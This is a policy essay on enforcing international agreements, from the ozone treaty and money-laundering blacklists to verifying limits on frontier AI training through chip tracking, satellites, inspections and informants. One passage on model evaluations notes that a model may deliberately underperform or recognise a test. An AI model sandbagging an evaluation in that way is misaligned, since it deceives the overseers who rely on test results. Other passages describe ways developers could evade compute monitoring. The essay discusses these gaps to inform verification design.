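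A limit on frontier training would need something similar to win over the companies it restrains. If developers found safer methods that produced equally profitable models, the leading developers might welcome a rule that forced their rivals to use those methods. Without such methods, they would be giving up a product with nothing to sell in its place.

### Why joining becomes worthwhile

Barrett, who described the choice between narrow and broad treaties, treats participation as a harder problem than compliance. Since states can stay out of a treaty or leave it, one that makes leaving unattractive has already solved much of the compliance problem. He attributes the ozone treaty's success to its trade restrictions, which made membership more attractive as more states joined.

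This example assumes 20 states and uses the earlier numbers, so a state that exercises restraint loses 10, and every state, itself included, gains 3. Joining therefore brings a state a net loss of 7. The example also assumes that each member stops trading with outsiders, and that an outsider loses 1 for each member.

| Members already in | Net loss from joining | Loss from staying out | Better choice |
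|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | Stay out |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | Stay out |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | Either |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | Join |
| 19 | 7 | 19 | Join |

A state gains by joining once more than seven states have joined. With fewer than seven, members leave because each would save more by leaving than it would lose in trade. Above seven, each new member gives the remaining outsiders more reason to join, until all 20 states are members. No state then loses any trade, because there are no outsiders left to punish.

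The difficulty is getting the first eight states to join. One solution is a clause under which the treaty takes effect only when eight states have ratified it. A state considering whether to ratify then faces three possibilities:

- If fewer than seven others ratify, the treaty never starts, and ratifying costs nothing.
- If exactly seven others ratify, its own decision starts the treaty. It then gets 8 × 3 − 10 = 14, compared with nothing if it refuses.
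- If eight or more others ratify, staying out would cost at least 8 and joining costs 7.

When a treaty takes effect only after enough states have ratified it, ratifying is never the worse choice. The Montreal Protocol, for example, required ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the ozone-depleting substances it controlled.

The example also shows why the Multilateral Fund gave grants to poor states. A poor state facing a net cost of 12 would wait until more than 12 others had joined. A grant of 5 reduces its cost to 7, so it is willing to join as early as the rest.

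### When a threat to cut trade fails

Like other punishments that also hurt those who impose them, a trade ban deters outsiders only if they expect the members to carry it out. Suppose each member would lose 0.4 by cutting off trade in CFCs with one outside country, but 0.6 by continuing to trade, because factories would move to that country and sell the chemicals back to the members. The members do better by imposing the ban, so the outsider should believe that they will. Barrett argues that this made the ozone treaty's trade restrictions credible. Chemical companies in member countries also wanted the ban because it kept out cheap competitors.

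Now suppose the members threaten to stop all trade with the outsider, and each would lose 2 by doing so. That is more than they would lose from the factories moving, so the outsider can expect them to keep trading. Threats are also weak against a country that sells something the members cannot replace, or one large enough to retaliate.

Climate treaties have had this problem. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions but did not ban goods from countries outside it. Almost every product takes energy to make, so such a ban would have covered most trade. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada, which was going to miss its target by a wide margin, announced in 2011 that it would leave. Canada broke no promise by leaving, which illustrates Barrett's point about participation.

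AI certification schemes that borrow these trade measures would also work only if members could bear to lose the trade. Members could probably do without uncertified AI services from a small country, but they would find it much harder to refuse those from the United States or China, or to cut off a country that makes most of their chips.

### The return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol's most serious known breach involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues announced that since 2012 the amount in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast as in the previous decade. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, and that the increase probably came from eastern Asia.

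The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached foam manufacturers in China. Eighteen companies in ten provinces told it that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced the gas with measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The origin of the rest is unknown, partly because many regions had no station close enough to detect it.

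China disputed the scale of the production but inspected its foam industry, closed illegal factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019, global emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes, roughly 18,000 tonnes below the 2014–17 average and close to their level before the rise. The members questioned China at their meetings but never suspended its privileges.

This episode is good evidence for the managerial view that exposure can be enough to restore compliance. China had also accepted money from the Multilateral Fund to end CFC production, so the discovery was embarrassing. Stopping was cheap because legal substitutes were available. A government whose leading AI laboratory was breaking a training limit would have much more to lose by making it stop.

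The breach took five to six years to discover. The ozone layer could withstand that delay because it recovers over decades and the illegal gas slowed its recovery only slightly. A company can finish an AI training run in months, so detection that slow would come years after the run had ended.

### A small club with worldwide standards

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules for most of the world without a treaty. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, the practice of disguising the profits of crime. It had 16 members at the start, all rich and most home to major financial centres, and 39 by 2019, according to GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*. Countries are tempted to free-ride because one with lax checks on depositors can attract money from countries with stricter checks.

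The task force's 40 recommendations include that countries should make money laundering a crime and that banks should find out who really owns each account and report suspicious payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the task force added rules against financing terrorism. Most countries outside the task force belong to one of nine regional bodies that have adopted the same standards, but these countries have much less say in writing them.

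A team of experts from other governments and international organisations reviews each country about once every ten years. They study its laws, visit it and write a report, which the members discuss before publishing. A country with serious weaknesses that promises to correct them goes on the grey list and must report on its progress. The worst cases go on the black list. The task force has also told governments to make their banks restrict business with North Korea and Iran.

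The task force's founders rejected blacklists, and it relied on peer pressure for 11 years. But in 2000 and 2001 it blacklisted 23 countries and territories, and it has revised the listing procedure several times since.

The Financial Action Task Force cannot fine anyone, and its lists matter mainly because banks may respond to them. Banks have reason to be careful, since the United States can fine them or cut them off from the dollar. In 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and other banks stopped dealing with it. In 2012 HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion for failing to control money laundering. Although the task force is multilateral, its lists are feared partly because the United States controls the world's main currency.

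### Do the lists work?

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that blacklisting works through market enforcement, in which banks treat a listed country as risky and move their business elsewhere, and the government changes its laws to get the business back. Morse tested this argument with survival analysis, which estimates how a condition such as being listed changes the chance that a country will act in a given period. Listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. It also led international banks to move resources away from the listed countries.

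Thailand followed this pattern. The task force moved it to a more serious list in February 2012, Thailand passed a law on terrorist financing a year later, and the task force removed it from the lists in June 2013. But diplomats and officials also press listed countries, and the task force tells those countries exactly which laws to pass, so the new laws alone don't show that banks caused the change.

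Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question the role of the banks. Using a fuller record of the lists, they found no statistically significant link between listing and four kinds of international finance: bank lending, purchases of shares and bonds, direct investment and World Bank aid. They suggest that banks give the lists little attention because they already have dozens of others to check and can buy detailed information about individual customers. Governments still believe a listing will hurt them, so they act to avoid one.

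*Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study from the Inter-American Development Bank, reaches the opposite conclusion about the financial effects. It estimates that grey-listing cuts banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and that countries recover only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after they leave the list. The studies use different data and methods, and neither settles the matter. The evidence that governments fear being listed is stronger than the evidence that listing harms them. Fear can keep the threat effective for a long time, but the threat may become less effective if governments learn that listing does them little harm.

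The task force also asks countries to do more than pass laws. Its 2022 review found that 76 per cent of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But fewer than one in ten were effective at stopping criminals from hiding behind companies.

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this weakness by posing as consultants and sending more than 7,000 emails to firms around the world that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for none at all. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

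Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) report estimates that authorities intercept 0.1 to 1.1 per cent of criminal money. They note that these figures leave out the crimes that the rules deter and the extra expense the rules impose on criminals. Even so, with so little money intercepted, the number of countries with the right laws is a poor measure of how far the rules have reduced money laundering.

Critics also accuse the task force of favoritism. Afronomicslaw's *Grey-Listing, Global Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and the Classic Divide* complains that it had not then listed Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg or Japan, which are among the largest suppliers of financial secrecy. The United States has not been listed either, although the task force gave it the lowest possible rating in 2016 for letting people hide who owns companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 to correct this, but in 2025 the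 Treasury exempted American companies from it.

An AI version of the task force could begin with a few countries and spread without a treaty, and it would probably get other countries to pass laws on safety frameworks and incident reports quickly. It would need a separate way to check whether developers followed those laws. It would also need an equivalent of the banks, such as cloud companies or investors that avoided listed countries.

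### What happens on average

One treaty can succeed for unusual reasons, so researchers have also looked for patterns across many. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, carried out the largest such review. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the authors to combine their results, and they covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

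Treaties on trade and finance generally had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Studies of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, for instance, linked it to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards because they suffer few consequences for breaking them.

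The team then compared four treaty features: transparency rules, oversight, a complaints procedure, and enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. This looks like strong support for the enforcement view. The protocol for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed enforcement among the planned comparisons, so the team did not pick it out after seeing the results.

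But the finding is based on very few treaties. Enforcement mechanisms appeared in 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties, 2 of the 5 environmental ones and none of the other 28, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. Outside trade and finance, the evidence for enforcement seems to come from just two environmental treaties. Anything else those two had in common could explain the result equally well.

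The subject of a treaty also affects whether states can enforce it. In trade, a country that loses sales because another breaks the rules has a reason to complain and can withdraw its own concessions. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that no government loses in the same way when another mistreats its own citizens. Trade treaties may work better than human rights treaties because of this mutual interest, and adding penalties to a human rights treaty would not create that interest. An AI training limit would fall between the two, because each state would benefit from the others' restraint but could punish a breach only by giving up its own restraint or something else it valued.

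In the review, treaties also appeared to achieve less when more states had negotiated them, perhaps because each state weakened the text. Effects were largest when researchers measured them from the date of signature, much smaller from ratification, and absent from the date a treaty came into force, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Hoffman takes this as a sign that negotiating and signing change governments' behaviour more than legal obligation does. Governments may instead sign when they have already decided to change.

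A further difficulty is that the team combined the studies by converting each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance. A small effect in a large dataset can have a higher Z-statistic than a large effect in a small dataset. The averages therefore show which treaties have detectable effects, but not how large those effects are.

### Do treaties change states or attract the willing?

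Suppose six countries already test all their AI models and four test none. The six sign a treaty that requires testing, and the four refuse. Members then comply perfectly while non-members test nothing, although the treaty has not changed any country's behavior. Researchers call this problem selection, and a long debate over one rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows how hard it is to solve.

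Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for everyday international transactions, such as imports. A 2000 study by Simmons covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. After allowing for differences such as economic growth and trade volatility, she found that those that had accepted the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict these payments. She concluded that a public legal promise puts a government's reputation at stake.

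*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) reexamined the same data and found that the share of countries with restrictions began to fall about four years before they signed, from 70 per cent to 31 per cent. In those years they behaved much like countries that had already signed. The IMF encouraged countries to accept the article once they had removed most of their restrictions, so the signatories were largely those that had already complied.

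Von Stein then built a statistical model that allowed for hidden influences, such as a government's commitment to open markets, on both signing and later behaviour. In this model the promise made countries 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in their first year without restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. She estimated that selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect the standard method found. On this view the article works as a screen, because joining takes so much effort that only governments planning to comply will do it, and investors can learn something from who has joined.

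Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can do both. A government that plans to comply may still be tempted to break its promise during a crisis, and its signature gives it another reason to resist. Simmons and Hopkins also reran von Stein's model on the assumption that hidden influences did not matter. For countries one year past their last restriction, the estimated effect was 16 points, compared with 13 when the model allowed for those influences. Most of the difference from the original result therefore came from other choices, including how each model treated the time since a country's last restriction.

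They then tried matching, which paired countries that signed with countries that did not but had similar incomes, trade, political systems and records of restrictions. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 countries that signed. By their estimate, signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24 percentage points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 43. Matching works only if the pairs don't differ in some important way that nobody measured, and von Stein had raised the possibility of such a difference.

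The reply gives strong evidence that Article VIII had some effect, although the size of that effect remains uncertain. Both sides also agree that states already willing to comply are more likely to join. If the same is true of AI, the first members of a strict agreement will probably be the countries that need it least, and we could infer little from their good record about how a reluctant power would behave.

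These comparisons also require states outside the treaty. The Montreal Protocol no longer has any, because every state has joined. Even in its early years, comparing members with non-members would have missed part of its effect, since the new chemicals became available to non-members too. A treaty among the few states able to train frontier models would leave almost no similar countries for comparison, so its supporters would have to rely on direct evidence of what each member's developers were doing.

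## Could a breach of a frontier AI rule be detected in time?

A leading power needs timely evidence of a breach as much as a shared institution does. Neither can punish a training run that it never discovers, and a longer delay before punishment makes cheating more attractive. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a monitor provides no warning if they find a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

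A developer can break a training limit at a data centre that monitors know about or at a secret one. A secret site takes months to build and fill with chips, so monitors have many chances to notice it. A known site could start a forbidden run immediately, and it would look no different from outside.

### How big a forbidden run would be

The usual unit for counting chips is Nvidia's H100, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Training never keeps a chip fully busy, so assume that it sustains about 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip performs

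4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

A run of 10²⁴ operations therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips running for a month. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 100,000 chips running for the same length of time.

| Size of run | Chips needed for a month | Power | What a satellite would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large data centre |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | About 10 MW | A modest building with unusually large cooling towers |
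| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's |
| 10²³ | 100 | About 0.1 MW | Something the size of a shipping container |

The power figures and site descriptions for the three smaller sizes come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The power figure for the largest size assumes that each chip uses the same amount of power.

A limit of 10²⁶ is clearly easier to enforce than one of 10²⁴, but a developer could try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. About 8,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ in a year, and a site of that size is slightly below the 10,000 chips at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite detection becomes reliable. A year-long run would give informants more time to come forward. Without a limit, the resulting model might also be out of date by the time it was finished, but if everyone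 else had obeyed the limit, it could still be the most capable in the world.

Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals to ban training runs above a set size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, or from 1,000 to a million chips running for a month. The lowest limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limit takes into account how capable current models already are and how far training methods might improve before an agreement began. Enforcing such a low limit means monitoring very small groups of chips. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on a draft treaty, calculates that 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in two years under favourable settings.

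A limit also has to fall as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. A system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and training it in a month would require 1,000 chips instead of 100,000. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. That would keep the limit relevant, but each reduction would make hidden runs harder to find.

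### Looking for hidden chips

Chip production is the easiest stage to watch because few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a declared data centre.

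Monitoring would start with an incomplete record of the chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of these are probably in ordinary small data centres, but a million chips would be enough for ten simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

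Sales records also fail when a buyer passes chips on. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, some through universities and some through Southeast Asia. Regulators could look for such diversions by checking where chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading method, in which a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. The signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal, for example, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

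*Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, considers this method feasible if physical inspections back it up, but argues that its shortcomings have received too little attention. One is that a chip that never goes online sends no reply, and the missing reply alone doesn't show whether the chip was smuggled or is broken. CSET recommends that a trusted third party run the servers, because a chipmaker checking its own customers would have a conflict of interest.

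Location checks have begun on a small scale. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would make some foreign cloud companies use its tracking tool for American government audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool then covered more than 100,000 chips, enough for a month-long training run of 10²⁶ operations but a tiny share of the world's stock. The Chip Security Act, which would require tracking, was still before Congress in December. Nvidia's trade association had called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable, but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

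A location check can also miss forbidden work on a chip that is where it should be, because it doesn't show who is using the chip or what for. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of buying them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore separates three checks: where a chip is, who is using it, and what for.

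Satellites can find large sites that are missing from the records. A data centre with 10,000 chips needs a row of cooling towers, which looks odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends infrared cameras because computing hardware gives off a lot of heat. But a government could build underground or disguise a site as a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with up to 100,000 chips, although they think one that large would be hard to hide.

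Electricity records can also help detect data centres, which draw a heavy, steady load. But cryptocurrency mines draw a similar load, and some in the United States use as much as 500 MW, so one could be mistaken for the other. Outsiders would need the electricity company's cooperation, or spies, to get the records.

Private groups already use satellite images to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that images of xAI's site in Memphis and a site in the United Arab Emirates did not match the official accounts of their construction. But Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect survey of a building may not reveal which company is using it.

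### Checking a known data centre

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors. Inside a data centre, inspectors can count the chips, compare the total with sales records, see how the chips are connected and ask for logs of the chips' work. But nobody can tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, and an operator can falsify a log.

Inspectors would therefore check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing power. A site with 100,000 chips can perform about 10²⁶ operations in a month. If the operator declares 6 × 10²⁵, inspectors must establish whether the chips stood idle for the rest of the time. A measurement error of 5 per cent could also conceal 5 × 10²⁴ operations a month, which is a twentieth of a 10²⁶ limit but five times a 10²⁴ limit.

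Inspectors would also need to test whether the declared work was genuine. An operator could save copies of a model at several points during training, and inspectors could repeat a few stretches of the training on their own computers and compare the results. A dishonest operator might design its code and data to pass that test, so inspectors would need ways to detect this.

Devices on or beside the chips could provide more reliable records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds. Security features inside a chip could produce a signed log of its activity. Network taps could copy the data that chips exchange, so monitors could compare it with the declared work. Power sensors could show roughly how hard the chips were working.

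The features inside chips could eventually be the most precise, but a state would have to trust that the manufacturer had not hidden a way around them. Taps and sensors partly avoid that problem and could be fitted to existing chips. But monitors might need one for every chip to get precise results, which would mean millions of devices. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably evade all three kinds until engineers make substantial progress.

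Testing the finished model shows what it can do, whether or not its developer declared the compute honestly, so testing could expose a dangerous model that stayed below the compute limit. But the test comes after much of the training, and the developer could submit one model and use another. The model may also underperform, either because its developer trained it to or because it recognises the test, so a result that suggests the model is safe is weaker evidence than one that suggests it is dangerous. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, regard deliberate underperformance as a very difficult unsolved problem.

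### Informants and intelligence agencies

Large projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with its first Gemini models. Suppose that each of 287 people who knew about a breach had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94 per cent.

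If only 20 people knew, the chance would be 18 per cent. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government that threatens one employee's family frightens the others too. A careful cheat would also choose a small, loyal team, and small teams will become more capable as AI systems take over research work.

Baker and colleagues suggest giving staff regular private meetings with monitors, anonymous ways to report and financial rewards. Monitors could also interview employees and compare their answers. Contradictions might expose lies, but a well-prepared team could keep its answers consistent. These methods need no new technology, so states could introduce them faster than chip devices.

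Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computer networks without the target state's consent. But the defectors who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme came forward more than a decade after it began. An agency that took as long to find an AI project would be far too late.

| Source of evidence | Use in late 2026 | Who could operate it |
|---|---|---|
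| Production and sales records | Companies keep them, but there is no shared register | The states that host chipmakers, or a registry they agree to supply |
| Location checks | Early commercial use | A chipmaker, a government or a trusted third party |
| Satellite images | Routine, including by private groups | Any state or group that can buy the images |
| Electricity records | Utilities have them, but not for checking AI agreements | The host government, or outsiders with its help |
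| On-site inspection | Checks on some exported chips, but not on training under a treaty | An exporting state or a shared inspectorate, if the host allows it |
| Devices on or beside chips | Basic security features only | States that have jointly examined the devices |
| Model evaluations | In use, often voluntary | Developers, governments or outside evaluators |
| Staff reports and interviews | National whistleblower laws, but no treaty programme | National regulators or a shared inspectorate |
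| Intelligence | In use | States with capable agencies |

### What compute counts miss

Monitors could count every operation correctly and still miss a dangerous system, because compute is only a rough measure of danger. For example, training methods can improve enough to produce a dangerous system under the compute limit before negotiators lower it.

Developers can also spread training across many places. A run of 10²⁶ operations could use 1,000 chips at each of 100 sites, none of which would stand out from above. The sites would have to exchange data, which slows training, but researchers are reducing the amount needed. Chip tracking and informants would still help if the rule treats the 100 sites as one run. If each site belonged to a different company in a different country, monitors would also have to prove that the companies were working together.

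A third gap is inference compute, which is the compute used to run a trained model. Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026) that the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations but sets no threshold for inference. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Developers can also build software around it that supplies tools and memory, or compress its abilities into a smaller model that runs on consumer hardware.

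Ansari gives the example of a capability that would normally require 10²⁶ training operations but might require only 10²⁴ if the model did more work for each answer. The developer could then train the model with 1,000 chips instead of 100,000, but would need extra chips whenever it used the model. A company with millions of customers would need large data centres, which monitors could probably find, but a laboratory that used the model only for its own research might not need them.

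Ansari assesses 20 ways to govern inference, including identity checks on cloud customers and proof that a company is running the model it claims to run. Fifteen already have some basis in commercial products, though that does not mean they would withstand cheating. Ansari rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state controls the computers the checks depend on. A second reviewer who rated seven of the methods agreed with Ansari on five, so the count of 15 is partly a matter of judgement. Still, the assessment suggests that rules on inference would work much better for governments supervising companies than for governments supervising one another.

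### National intelligence compared with shared inspection

A leading power would rely mostly on its own intelligence agencies, while a multilateral arrangement would need a joint inspectorate. Intelligence agencies can cover secret sites and states outside the agreement, whereas inspectors can go only where the agreement lets them. Once inside, however, inspectors can count chips and question staff, which spies rarely can. Intelligence also tends to be one-sided, since American agencies, for example, have little reason to publicise a breach by an American laboratory. Baker and colleagues suggest that other countries could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, though this would not reveal a breach that both powers preferred to ignore.

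A state cannot easily hide a violation from an intelligence agency if it doesn't know how the agency is watching. But the agency may be unable to use what it learns without exposing an informant or a hacked network, so a violator could go unpunished even after being discovered. An inspectorate has to agree its main methods with the states it inspects, which lets those states study the methods for weaknesses, but it can present its evidence openly.

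Open evidence is also easier for other countries to believe. In 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that its intelligence showed Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. UN inspectors had not found any, several governments were unconvinced, and searches after the American-led invasion found no stockpiles. A leading power that accused a rival of secretly training a model would face similar doubts, especially if punishing the rival also helped its own companies. Members of a shared inspectorate can question its evidence before they act on it, although the inspectorate could still be biased.

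Inspection puts more secrets at risk and requires the owner's consent, which is hard to get. One data centre may handle commercial products, intelligence analysis and military work. Daley points out that inspectors checking a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Even routine reports could reveal a great deal if a rival combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. Intelligence agencies do not need consent, but they collect more than evidence of a breach and may also steal the model.

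Daley proposes that a jointly governed technical body receive only narrow records of chip use and ask for closer access when something looks wrong. The inspected state should be able to check what the body collected, kept and passed on. Daley admits that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state. If states share less because they fear inspection will reveal too much, their rivals will be less certain that they are complying and will ask for more access, which will increase that fear.

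Nuclear test-ban talks stalled over verification in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Scientists could estimate how well instruments distinguished explosions from earthquakes, but not decide how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspection. Negotiators of a limit on AI training would have to settle how large a secret training run the system must catch, how likely it must be to catch it, and how quickly. Otherwise opponents could reject any agreement by describing a way to cheat that monitors might miss.

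National intelligence and shared inspection can also support each other, as they have in nuclear inspections. An intelligence agency could tell inspectors where a suspicious building is, and the inspectors could then visit it and report what they found. They would need to be free to say that the agency was wrong.

### Chips that need several states' permission

Petrie and colleagues propose hardware that would reduce the need to trust either spies or inspectors. It would work like this for a training limit:

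1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which handles all data and instructions going in or out.
2. The second processors exchange signed messages, so they can count the operations in a run that uses thousands of chips.
3. They report only what the rule requires, for instance that a run stayed below 10²⁶ operations, without disclosing the model or the exact count.
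4. If a run is about to pass the limit, they stop it unless enough states have signed an electronic permission.

Opening the case would erase the secret key that the chip uses to sign its reports, so nobody would trust its later reports. The design could also disable the chip permanently. To keep the rules current, each chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working.

The number of states that must sign makes a large difference. Suppose five states hold keys. If one signature is enough, each state can approve its own companies' runs, and the limit restrains none of them. If all five must sign, any one can block a competitor's run for commercial reasons. If four must sign, no single state can block a run, but four allies could approve one another's runs and refuse the fifth state's.

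The same technology could serve a leading power acting alone. Foster plans to propose an American law under which every advanced processor would have to confirm it had a licence before going online. If the United States alone issued the licences, other countries would depend on its goodwill to keep their data centres running. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

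Jointly controlled chips do not yet exist in a form that rival states could rely on. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure. A state that makes its own chips could leave the hardware out, so monitors would still have to watch its factories. Chips already in use are a more temporary problem, because *If Anyone Builds It* puts their working life at a few years. If every factory fitted the hardware to new chips, most of the world's AI computing power could come under the rule within that time. Until then, states would have to keep looking for hidden older chips.

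## Do rival companies follow rules that a leading company adopts?

No international body yet inspects frontier training, so much of the evidence about it in 2026 came from outsiders whom the developers let in. Anthropic promised to give such outsiders nearly as much access as an employee has, and urged its rivals to do the same. Their response over the following months was a test of whether one company can set rules for others.

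### The levers a company has

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that a safety practice is workable and its rivals copy it because they compete for the same staff and customers. For example, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 to strengthen safeguards as models became more dangerous. Other leading companies then released similar policies, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic's example may not have been the only reason, since governments were also asking for such policies.

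Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward. He gives no names, so outsiders cannot check this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the idea but worries that some recruits praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic (Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

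Competition for researchers can push a rival to adopt a safety practice only if the practice costs less than losing them would. Suppose a practice costs a rival $20 million a year, and that without it the rival would lose ten researchers whom it values at $3 million each. Adopting the practice leaves it $10 million better off. If the practice were a delay that cost $200 million in sales, the rival would accept losing the researchers.

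Shared standards spread easily when they make a product more useful. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. Adopting a limit on training does not make a rival's product more useful.

A company can also attach conditions to the use of its models, but these conditions have little effect on a rival that has its own models. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service. OpenAI released GPT-5 the following week.

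The remaining option for a leading company is to lobby for laws that bind its rivals too. Anthropic backed the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and in June 2026 Amodei also called for compulsory outside testing, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

| Lever | Why a rival might follow | What a rival loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Example | It learns that the practice is workable | Nothing directly |
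| Shared standards | Its products work with other companies' | Convenience |
| Access to models | It wants to use the leader's model | Little, if it has a comparable model |
| Hiring and customers | It wants staff and sales | The people who care about the practice |
| Lobbying for a law | The government can penalise it | Whatever penalty the law sets, where the law applies |

Only the last of these can compel a rival that has its own model and is willing to lose some staff and customers.

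### The September pledge and what followed

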